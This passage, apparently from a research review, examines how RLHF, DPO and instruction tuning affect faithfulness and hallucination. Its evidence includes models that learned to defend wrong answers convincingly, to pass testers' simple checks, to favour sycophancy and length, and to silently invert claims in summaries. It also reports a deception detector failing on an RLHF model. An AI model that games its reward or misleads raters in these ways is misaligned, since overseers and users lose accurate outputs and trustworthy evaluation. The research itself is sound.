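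These results may reveal little about ordinary RLHF, however, because the training gave the reading model hardly any chance to learn the right answers. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that it cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only score an argument on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

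They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text seems to account for most of the gain. It doesn't explain every difference from the original experiment, because even with the shortened passages, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

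Wen and colleagues told their critics that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check a long source either. That is true of some real supervision, but their paper doesn't mention these restrictions and presents its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, although they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems. Nobody yet knows whether raters would approve more wrong answers from the corrected model.

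The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that a model becomes better at defending wrong answers when the reward cannot depend on the source. Reward models for summaries normally do read the source, as Stiennon and colleagues' did, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. The difficulty human raters had is harder to dismiss. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage, roughly 3,700 words, in three minutes. Even before RLHF, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong half the time. People comparing two summaries of a long report may have much the same difficulty, though not with a source as short as the five-sentence Norbeck article.

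### Sycophancy and indifference to truth

A rater can also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of "the article about the Mill Street bridge closing for good", but the article says the closure should last six weeks. A faithful summary has to contradict the user, who might well give a higher rating to a sycophantic summary that leaves out how long the closure should last.

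Wen and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues both cite a 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues. By their accounts, the study found that training models to be helpful increased sycophancy, and that optimising for preferences could come at the expense of truth. Wen and colleagues note that in the part of the study that tested whether people were fooled, the prompt told the model to deceive them. Together with Shapira and colleagues' finding that rewards often favour agreement, the study makes a good case that preference training can produce sycophancy. However, the evidence mostly concerns users' beliefs and opinions, and models have fewer occasions to agree with anyone when writing a summary, unless the request contains a mistaken assumption.

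*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines a related failing, in which a model makes statements without regard for whether they are true. Unlike simple error, this can happen even when the model has the right information. The study tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that earlier researchers had trained with RLHF, and concludes that training directly on people's stated preferences systematically makes models more indifferent to truth. Both models came from the same earlier project, so the effect may partly reflect how that project collected its feedback. The study also tested five released models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on political topics, but testing only finished models can reveal indifference to truth without showing that RLHF caused it.

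### Over-optimisation

Even if raters made no mistakes, a reward model would only approximate their judgement. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against one before the approximation failed. They trained several summarisation models against the same early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. People then compared the models' summaries with Reddit users' own.

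Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people's preference for them levelled off and then fell, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Stiennon and colleagues printed samples from a model whose KL divergence from its starting point had reached 250 nats (units based on natural logarithms), compared with 14 for their final 6.7-billion-parameter model. They describe these summaries as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, though still conveying the rough gist of the post.

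Measuring such curves with people is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. They could then compare the proxy and gold scores at each point in the optimisation.

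The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, and the right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning.

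Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

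The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling needs no experiment. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$. If no two outputs tie, the divergence between these distributions is

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

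For $n = 16$, the divergence is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats, so $d$ is about 1.35. Going from 16 samples to 60,000 raises the divergence only to 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, because it also changes the model in ways unrelated to the reward. KL divergence is therefore useful for measuring optimisation within one method but misleading for comparing methods. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' final model, at 14 nats, was not necessarily more heavily optimised than a best-of-60,000 model.

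Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the model's starting point. It kept the model from moving further away, much as ending the training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

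The fall in gold score also implies that some outputs earn high proxy scores *because* they are unusual in a way that the reward model misjudges. Suppose instead that the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score would then bring half a point of gold score on average. Optimisation would raise the average gold score more slowly than the proxy score but would never lower it, so noise of this kind cannot fully explain the fall.

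None of this measures faithfulness, because the gold reward model predicts what raters prefer, not whether an output is true. If raters overlook made-up claims that are stated confidently, a gold model trained on their choices will probably fail to penalize them, and faithfulness could start to fall well before the gold score peaks.

DPO is still prone to over-optimisation, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and similar methods, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how win rates changed as the models moved away from their starting point. GPT-4 judged the outputs, so the curves show over-optimisation by an automatic judge's standards.

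### Length

Reward models overvalue length. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edits made the summary longer, the rates in the table were nearly equal, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people.

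The same reward model was good at detecting some unfaithful summaries. It scored the original summary higher than a version with the people's roles swapped about 97% of the time. It was less reliable on subtler changes. One summary described a friend smashing the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and ended "now I lost a good friend". A rater corrected "friend" to "phone", and the reward fell by 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of that size implies that 65% of raters would prefer the uncorrected version. This was the only one of seven examples in which an improvement lowered the score, but the seven were chosen at random from small edits that had changed the reward a lot.

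In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human preferences between long answers to questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with synthetic preferences between replies in a conversation. They then grouped outputs by length and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each group. Longer outputs could not explain any gain within a group.

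They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the output has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is somewhat above the model's usual length. The table gives the results, including each method's win rate against the instruction-tuned starting model. Language models simulating human raters judged the outputs.

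| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a learned reward model on all three datasets. Yet longer outputs did not always win more often. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, because padding an answer with repetition would have taken the model far from its starting point, so it had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the length-only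 model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but barely changed on Stack.

Length mattered less in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, where it explained about a third of the RLHF model's lead over the supervised one. Their task capped summaries at 48 tokens, which limited the effect a bias towards length could have compared with more open-ended tasks. They also measured human preference, while the 2% for WebGPT is a share of the reward model's score.

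Singhal and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but the answers on WebGPT more than doubled in length. Even if the error rate per claim stayed the same, more of the answers would probably contain an error.

Attempts to remove the length bias have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, and leaving long outputs out of training. Outputs still became longer than before RLHF, and some of the stricter versions prevented the model from learning at all. Changing the reward model worked better. On WebGPT, the standard reward model predicted 61.5% of human choices, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training data so that longer answers did not win more often removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Augmenting the data instead reduced the correlation to 0.35, with accuracy at 62.5%.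 Augmentation also reduced the correlation on the other two datasets without lowering accuracy.

Correcting for length may leave other flaws for a model to exploit. In the study of DPO and similar methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not fix over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists confident-sounding answers alongside verbose ones as typical signs that a model is exploiting its reward, so a model that can no longer raise its reward through length might do so through a confident tone.

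### Better raters, better tools and better-informed rewards

Stiennon and colleagues' work offers some support for the view that these findings reflect careless feedback, and that developers can fix the problem by improving it. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters, answering questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their work. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The summaries also improved a great deal, but the team had changed the models and the training procedure too, so better raters can't explain all of the improvement.

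Combining raters helps as well. On one set of comparisons, individual raters agreed with a researcher 78% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters agreed 84% of the time. When researchers discussed their disagreements, their agreement rose to about 95%. Such discussion may be practical for an evaluation but not for tens of thousands of training comparisons. The task also gets harder as models improve. Raters agreed with each other on about 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model but only 60% of pairs from its RLHF version (with a standard error of about 6 points).

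Raters can agree with one another without attending to faithfulness. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models on different selections of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data, then used Kendall's tau to compare the models' scores for news summaries with expert ratings.

| Comparisons used for training | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
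|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement between raters | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 |

The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices on new comparisons. But it tracked faithfulness less than half as well as the model trained on the clearest cases, and less well than ROUGE-2, which scored 0.59. Developers who choose a reward model by how accurately it predicts human preferences could therefore pick one that is worse at detecting unfaithful summaries. The result needs repeating, because a random selection should also contain a range of agreement levels, yet the model trained on one scored 0.69. Each set had only 2,000 comparisons, so much of the difference between these two models could be chance.

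Asking raters to look for particular errors is a cheaper change. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters had just checked an output for errors, their overall scores followed the error marks more closely than the scores from people who gave only an overall rating. Checking first makes raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it can't help with the ones they miss. Although the crowdworkers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, they marked false claims in only 2.2% of the assertive outputs, while the researchers marked them in 24.6%.

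Tools can also fail when a model learns to pass their checks. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, yet made more mistakes in judging them. RLHF had trained the model to pass a few simple tests, chosen to imitate how the programmers usually test code. Wen and colleagues also adapted an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it was hardly better than chance on their own RLHF model.

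The strongest evidence that the reward signal can be repaired comes from experiments that changed what the reward depends on. Chandna and colleagues found that RLHF raised accuracy by 23 points, largely because they let the model and the reward model read the passage. Wen and colleagues similarly tested a reward based only on whether the answer or program was correct. Accuracy rose on both tasks, and raters' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than when the reward imitated human judgement. On the reading task, raters often answered "unsure" because the model had not been rewarded for making its arguments convincing.

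## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning and faithfulness

Instruction tuning uses no reward model, so its effect on faithfulness must come from the training examples and what the model could already do. Several groups have kept the training method fixed and changed only the examples. Their results are less favourable to instruction tuning than the human comparisons were, but few of these experiments compare a tuned model with its base model.

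### General instructions after grounded training

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's base model LLaMA-7B in two stages. In the first, the model answered questions about retrieved passages and summarised CNN/DailyMail articles, so every answer had to come from a supplied text. In the second, it learned from about 257,000 general instructions and responses from public collections such as Dolly and ShareGPT. The researchers removed instructions that came with a passage, so this stage gave the model no practice in keeping to a source.

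After the second stage, GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness on abstractive tasks (summaries and answers in full sentences) fell from 0.82 to 0.55, although the prompts included an instruction not to add information. Scores for short answers copied from a passage fell much less. ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference answers, hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.32, so a researcher using only that metric would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

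Output length could explain the fall in faithfulness, because the responses in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens and the CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged 76. Wu and colleagues therefore scored outputs no longer than the reference separately from those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and further in the longer one. This check doesn't account for rewording. SummaC, the metric they used, can give a low score to a sentence that correctly combines several from the source. If general instructions taught the model to paraphrase more, some of the measured fall is due to the metric rather than to less faithful outputs.

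The starting point is a more serious limitation. The model that scored 0.82 had just been trained on these tasks, and training it on a quarter of a million examples of other work would probably have lowered that score whatever the examples contained, so the fall is partly forgetting. The comparison also leaves out LLaMA-7B as it was before either stage of training, so it does not measure the difference between a base model and a tuned one.

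Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Training it on the grounded tasks made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter responses explain some of the drop. In a separate sample, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by only 22.0% among responses of similar length before and after training.

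The losses in both directions are consistent with forgetting, and mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of them. The table shows scores for Vicuna-7B and versions of it that were trained further. WikiSum was not in the training data.

| Further training | CNN/DailyMail faithfulness | MS MARCO faithfulness | WikiSum faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
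| Grounded tasks only | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds, mixed | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET with fewer, better examples | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The mixture kept nearly all of the faithfulness and most of the instruction following. Wu and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between the two, but the results in their third row suggest that it comes largely from training for one and then the other.

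The proposed remedy, RESET, starts from the model trained on the mixture. It samples several outputs for each prompt at different randomness settings, and automatic judges score them. Each output's total score is its task score plus twice its faithfulness score for grounded tasks, or twice its instruction-following score for general ones. The best output for each prompt goes into a new training set of 8,000 examples, and the model is then trained once more on that set. A second version sampled more outputs per prompt and kept only 2,000 examples, and it did as well as the first or better.

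These gains call for some caution because the same metrics were used to select the training examples and evaluate the result. Testing on WikiSum guards against memorising particular datasets, but the model could still have learned whatever raises SummaC scores, which could include copying.

### Tuning with and without a passage

The lack of passages in Wu and colleagues' second stage may have mattered more than the instructions themselves. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, isolated this factor. The work's earlier preprint, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), describes how they tuned base models on the same 29,000 examples in two ways. One version learned to produce the response $y$ from the instruction $x$ alone. The other also had a relevant passage $c$, where the dataset supplied one, and minimised

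$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, c, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

The sum covers only the response tokens, so training rewarded the model for using the passage but not for being able to reproduce it.

The preprint reports tests of both versions on eleven datasets, with a passage supplied each time. One dataset, NQ Conflict, is designed to show when a model fails to use the passage. The table gives scores out of 100, first for models tuned without passages and then for models tuned with them.

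| Base model | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since only one version was trained to answer with a passage provided. But the passage-trained models also directed most of their internal attention to the passage while generating text, whereas the others attended more to their own earlier output.

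When the test supplied no passage, the models trained with passages did about as well as the others or worse. The preprint suggests that a model given a passage containing the answer rarely has to recall facts during training and gradually loses some of them. It reports as evidence that a third version, which was also trained to predict the passage's text, remembered more but made less use of passages.

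Lee and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two models and sending each request to the more suitable one, which worked better than tuning a single model on both kinds of example. Wu and colleagues had more success with mixing, but their general tests didn't measure factual recall separately. Lee and colleagues tuned both of their models, so their experiment also measures the effect of the tuning data rather than the effect of tuning itself.

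### When the source is wrong

If the Norbeck article misprinted the bridge's opening date, a model that relies on its prompt would repeat the error, while one that relies on memory might correct it. Researchers can measure which source a model relies on by giving it a false version of a fact it learned in training.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four open instruction-tuned models with their base versions. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly unaided, added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to that option. The paragraph appeared in either a user turn or an assistant turn. The switching rates below are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

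| Model | Paragraph from the user, base → tuned | Paragraph from the assistant, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |

Tuning made three of the four models that Han and colleagues tested accept more misinformation from the assistant's turn as well as the user's, so it increased their reliance on the whole conversation. Han and colleagues conclude instead that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant's turns to the user's, and the ranking of the two did reverse in every model except Qwen.

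This is debatable as evidence of gullibility, because the prompt told the models to choose an answer "based on the document". A tuned model that picks the planted answer is following that instruction, whereas a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. This prompt cut the average rate on Natural Questions by 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini, but made little difference to the smaller open models.

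Three studies from 2026 mostly found the opposite effect, that tuning makes models less easily swayed by context. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of small base and tuned models a single false sentence, such as a claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models accepted it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When the same claim came in a longer passage with supporting detail, the base models accepted it at least 98% of the time and the tuned models 88% to 99%. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that tuning reduced the influence of context on factual answers without removing it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as easy to sway as tuned ones. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version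 agreed with the belief stated in the prompt 18.1% more often than its base version.

Differences in the type of claim and the instruction probably explain much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues used a persuasive paragraph and told the models to rely on it, while Pandere and colleagues got their largest effect from a bare assertion. With the longer passage, their base models were already so close to 100% that tuning could hardly have raised the figure. Tuning may make models better at following a document when asked to and at ignoring a stray claim otherwise, but none of these studies varied the instruction and the type of claim together.

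Relying more on the prompt can therefore improve faithfulness while harming factuality, but only when the source is wrong. These tests always use a false source, so any change in reliance improves one and worsens the other. When the source is accurate, relying on it improves both. The loss of stored facts in Lee and colleagues' experiment is a different kind of harm, because it appears when there is no source.

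### Imitating answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is closely associated with the argument that instruction tuning can teach a model to make things up. In an April 2023 talk called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he argued that supervised learning is not enough to prevent hallucination. The Decoder reported that he described one kind of hallucination as pattern completion, in which a model fails to express its uncertainty.

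The argument depends on what the model knew before instruction tuning. Suppose a training example asks when the Mill Street bridge opened, and a person has written "1931". If the model learned the date in pretraining, the example teaches it to report what it knows. If it didn't, training still rewards it for naming a year, which can teach it to answer other questions without knowing the answers. The people writing the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

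In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the base model a question about each fact, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the most likely answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was right.

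They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size and tested it on other questions. The table compares accuracy at the best point in training, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with accuracy after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions | Test questions on highly known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
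| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had once answered reliably. The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown examples from a mixed set made almost no difference. In a regression across all the mixtures, accuracy fell by an estimated 0.8 points or so for every tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned. On kinds of question absent from training, it fell by about 0.3 points per tenth.

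Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the late decline. In a half-and-half mixture, the model got 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer right, both at its best point and late in training, while accuracy under ordinary training fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of questions at its best point, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, compared with 43% under ordinary training.

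Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers without a source, and they passed through the instruction data 50 times, which few developers would do. Their experiment shows that training on facts a model doesn't know can do harm, but not how much harm it does in ordinary instruction tuning.

### Invention or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with newer models. As Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points. That accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. They dispute the explanation that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge, because in that case any unknown facts should lower accuracy by a similar amount.

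To test this, they taught the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million plausible names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

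Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between similar memories. In their simplified account, learning that new subject $j$ has answer $a_j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the model's internal vector for a subject, $u$ is its vector for an answer, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The brackets measure how closely two vectors align. Because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. Learning a fact about a random code does little damage because the code's vector barely overlaps with Milan's.

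This is good evidence that interference occurs, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess about places with ordinary names and treat codes as a separate case. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss of facts the model already knew, whereas Schulman's argument is mainly about what a model does when it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues that is closer to his claim. They found that tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data.

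Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested something similar with real instruction data. They split the responses into claims and questioned the base model, Qwen 3 4B, repeatedly to estimate which claims it could recall. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts. Each training set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the share of known claims differed. The results below are for 500 requests for short biographies.

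| Known share of factual claims in training | Requests refused | Supported claims written | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. This fits Schulman's argument that when training answers contain claims the model can't recall, it doesn't learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge. The all-known version was more accurate but produced far fewer supported claims, and going from half known to none made almost no difference. The answers in the all-known version also contained more claims on average (16.5, against 12.6 in the version with none), and the experiment didn't control for this.

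Ordinary instruction tuning may do little net damage to the facts a model has stored. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below the base model's. Accuracy instead ended 3.1 points above the base model's when they penalised drift from an earlier copy of the model, and 4.3 points above when they updated only the attention layers. Both versions still followed instructions better than the base model.

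All of this evidence concerns factuality when the model has no source text. In summarization, the nearest equivalent to an unknown fact is a detail in the training summary that isn't in the article, as in many XSum references. A model can match such a detail only by guessing or from memory. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Thulke and colleagues, in which removing training answers that were unfaithful to their passages made a model more faithful.

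### Why the human comparisons look better

The different starting points probably explain most of the contrast. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, whereas Wu and colleagues started with a model that already attempted it and scored 0.82. GPT-3 with five examples in its prompt is more comparable to that model, and on CNN/DailyMail there was almost no room for tuning to improve its faithfulness.

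The training data also differed. InstructGPT's prompts included some summarisation and some questions about supplied texts, and the model from its instruction-tuning stage hallucinated much less than GPT-3. Wu and colleagues removed such grounded tasks from their instruction data, and their mixed training shows how much difference it makes to add them back.

The metrics also measure different things. Raters give a model some credit for attempting the task, which SummaC scores do not include. Gekhman and colleagues counted the questions a model answered correctly from memory, and that count can fall without the model getting worse at reporting what an article says.

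Model size is a weaker explanation. Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may forget less when trained on something new. But tuned models of similar size did well in the human comparisons.

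## Faithfulness measured at each stage of preference training

The developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 published checkpoints of their models after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, so outside researchers can test one model at every stage. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints to study an error that ordinary summarisation benchmarks miss because their sources are uncontroversial. They asked models to summarise documents that made false or offensive claims, and checked whether the summaries reported those claims as written.

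### Paired documents and the FaithGap

The test set contains 940 pairs of short reports, averaging 264 words each. The reports in a pair are identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The claim agrees with what a model is likely to have learned in the *confirming* version and conflicts with it in the *opposing* version. In one pair, the confirming claim is that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the opposing claim is that they should sleep on their stomachs for the deepest and safest sleep.

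Of the pairs, 386 concern safety topics such as health misinformation and stereotypes about social groups. Another 248 concern facts and mathematics, such as a wrong value for an integral. The remaining 306 concern contested questions in politics, history and science, on which Zahraei and colleagues expected models to have no firm view.

Their main measure is the *FaithGap*, in percentage points:

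$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful share}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{faithful share}_{\text{opposing}}$$

A model that misreports 5% of both kinds of document has a FaithGap of zero, so the measure excludes ordinary mistakes. A positive gap means the model reports claims less faithfully when they contradict what it has learned.

Each model wrote a one-sentence summary of every document, and another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, sorted the summaries into eight types. The table shows four of the types, illustrated with invented summaries of the report that recommends stomach sleeping.

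| Type | Summary | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most deeply and safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Open disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that infants sleep most deeply and safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

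The other four types also count as unfaithful: inserting a judgement such as "falsely", adding a correction after the summary, treating the document as fiction or satire, and refusing.

Silent inversion is the hardest of these for a reader to detect, because the summary is fluent and its claim is true. When GPT-4o summarized a report claiming that radiation causes immediate death at any dose, it wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this, although the prompt had told it to report only what the document stated.

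Five people checked 100 of the automatic faithfulness labels, and their majority vote matched the label every time. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and all the summaries came from one model.

### The gap after each stage

The table gives the FaithGap after instruction tuning, after DPO and after RLVR, in that order. For the last column, the model was prompted to reason step by step before summarising.

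| Model | All topics | Safety topics | All topics, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 10.8 → 52.4 → 47.9 | 19.1 → 21.6 → 22.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 → 31.4 | 7.5 → 63.4 → 64.8 | 15.3 → 26.1 → 26.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 → 11.6 | 5.9 → 17.6 → 18.4 | 9.0 → 15.1 → 12.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 → 21.0 | 16.8 → 44.3 → 37.0 | 17.2 → 25.8 → 21.8 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in all four models when they summarised directly. RLVR then narrowed it by 3 or 4 points in two of them and left it almost unchanged in the other two. Every checkpoint stayed above 95% faithful on confirming documents, so the models had not become worse at summarising in general. The gap stayed within 3 points of zero on contested questions.

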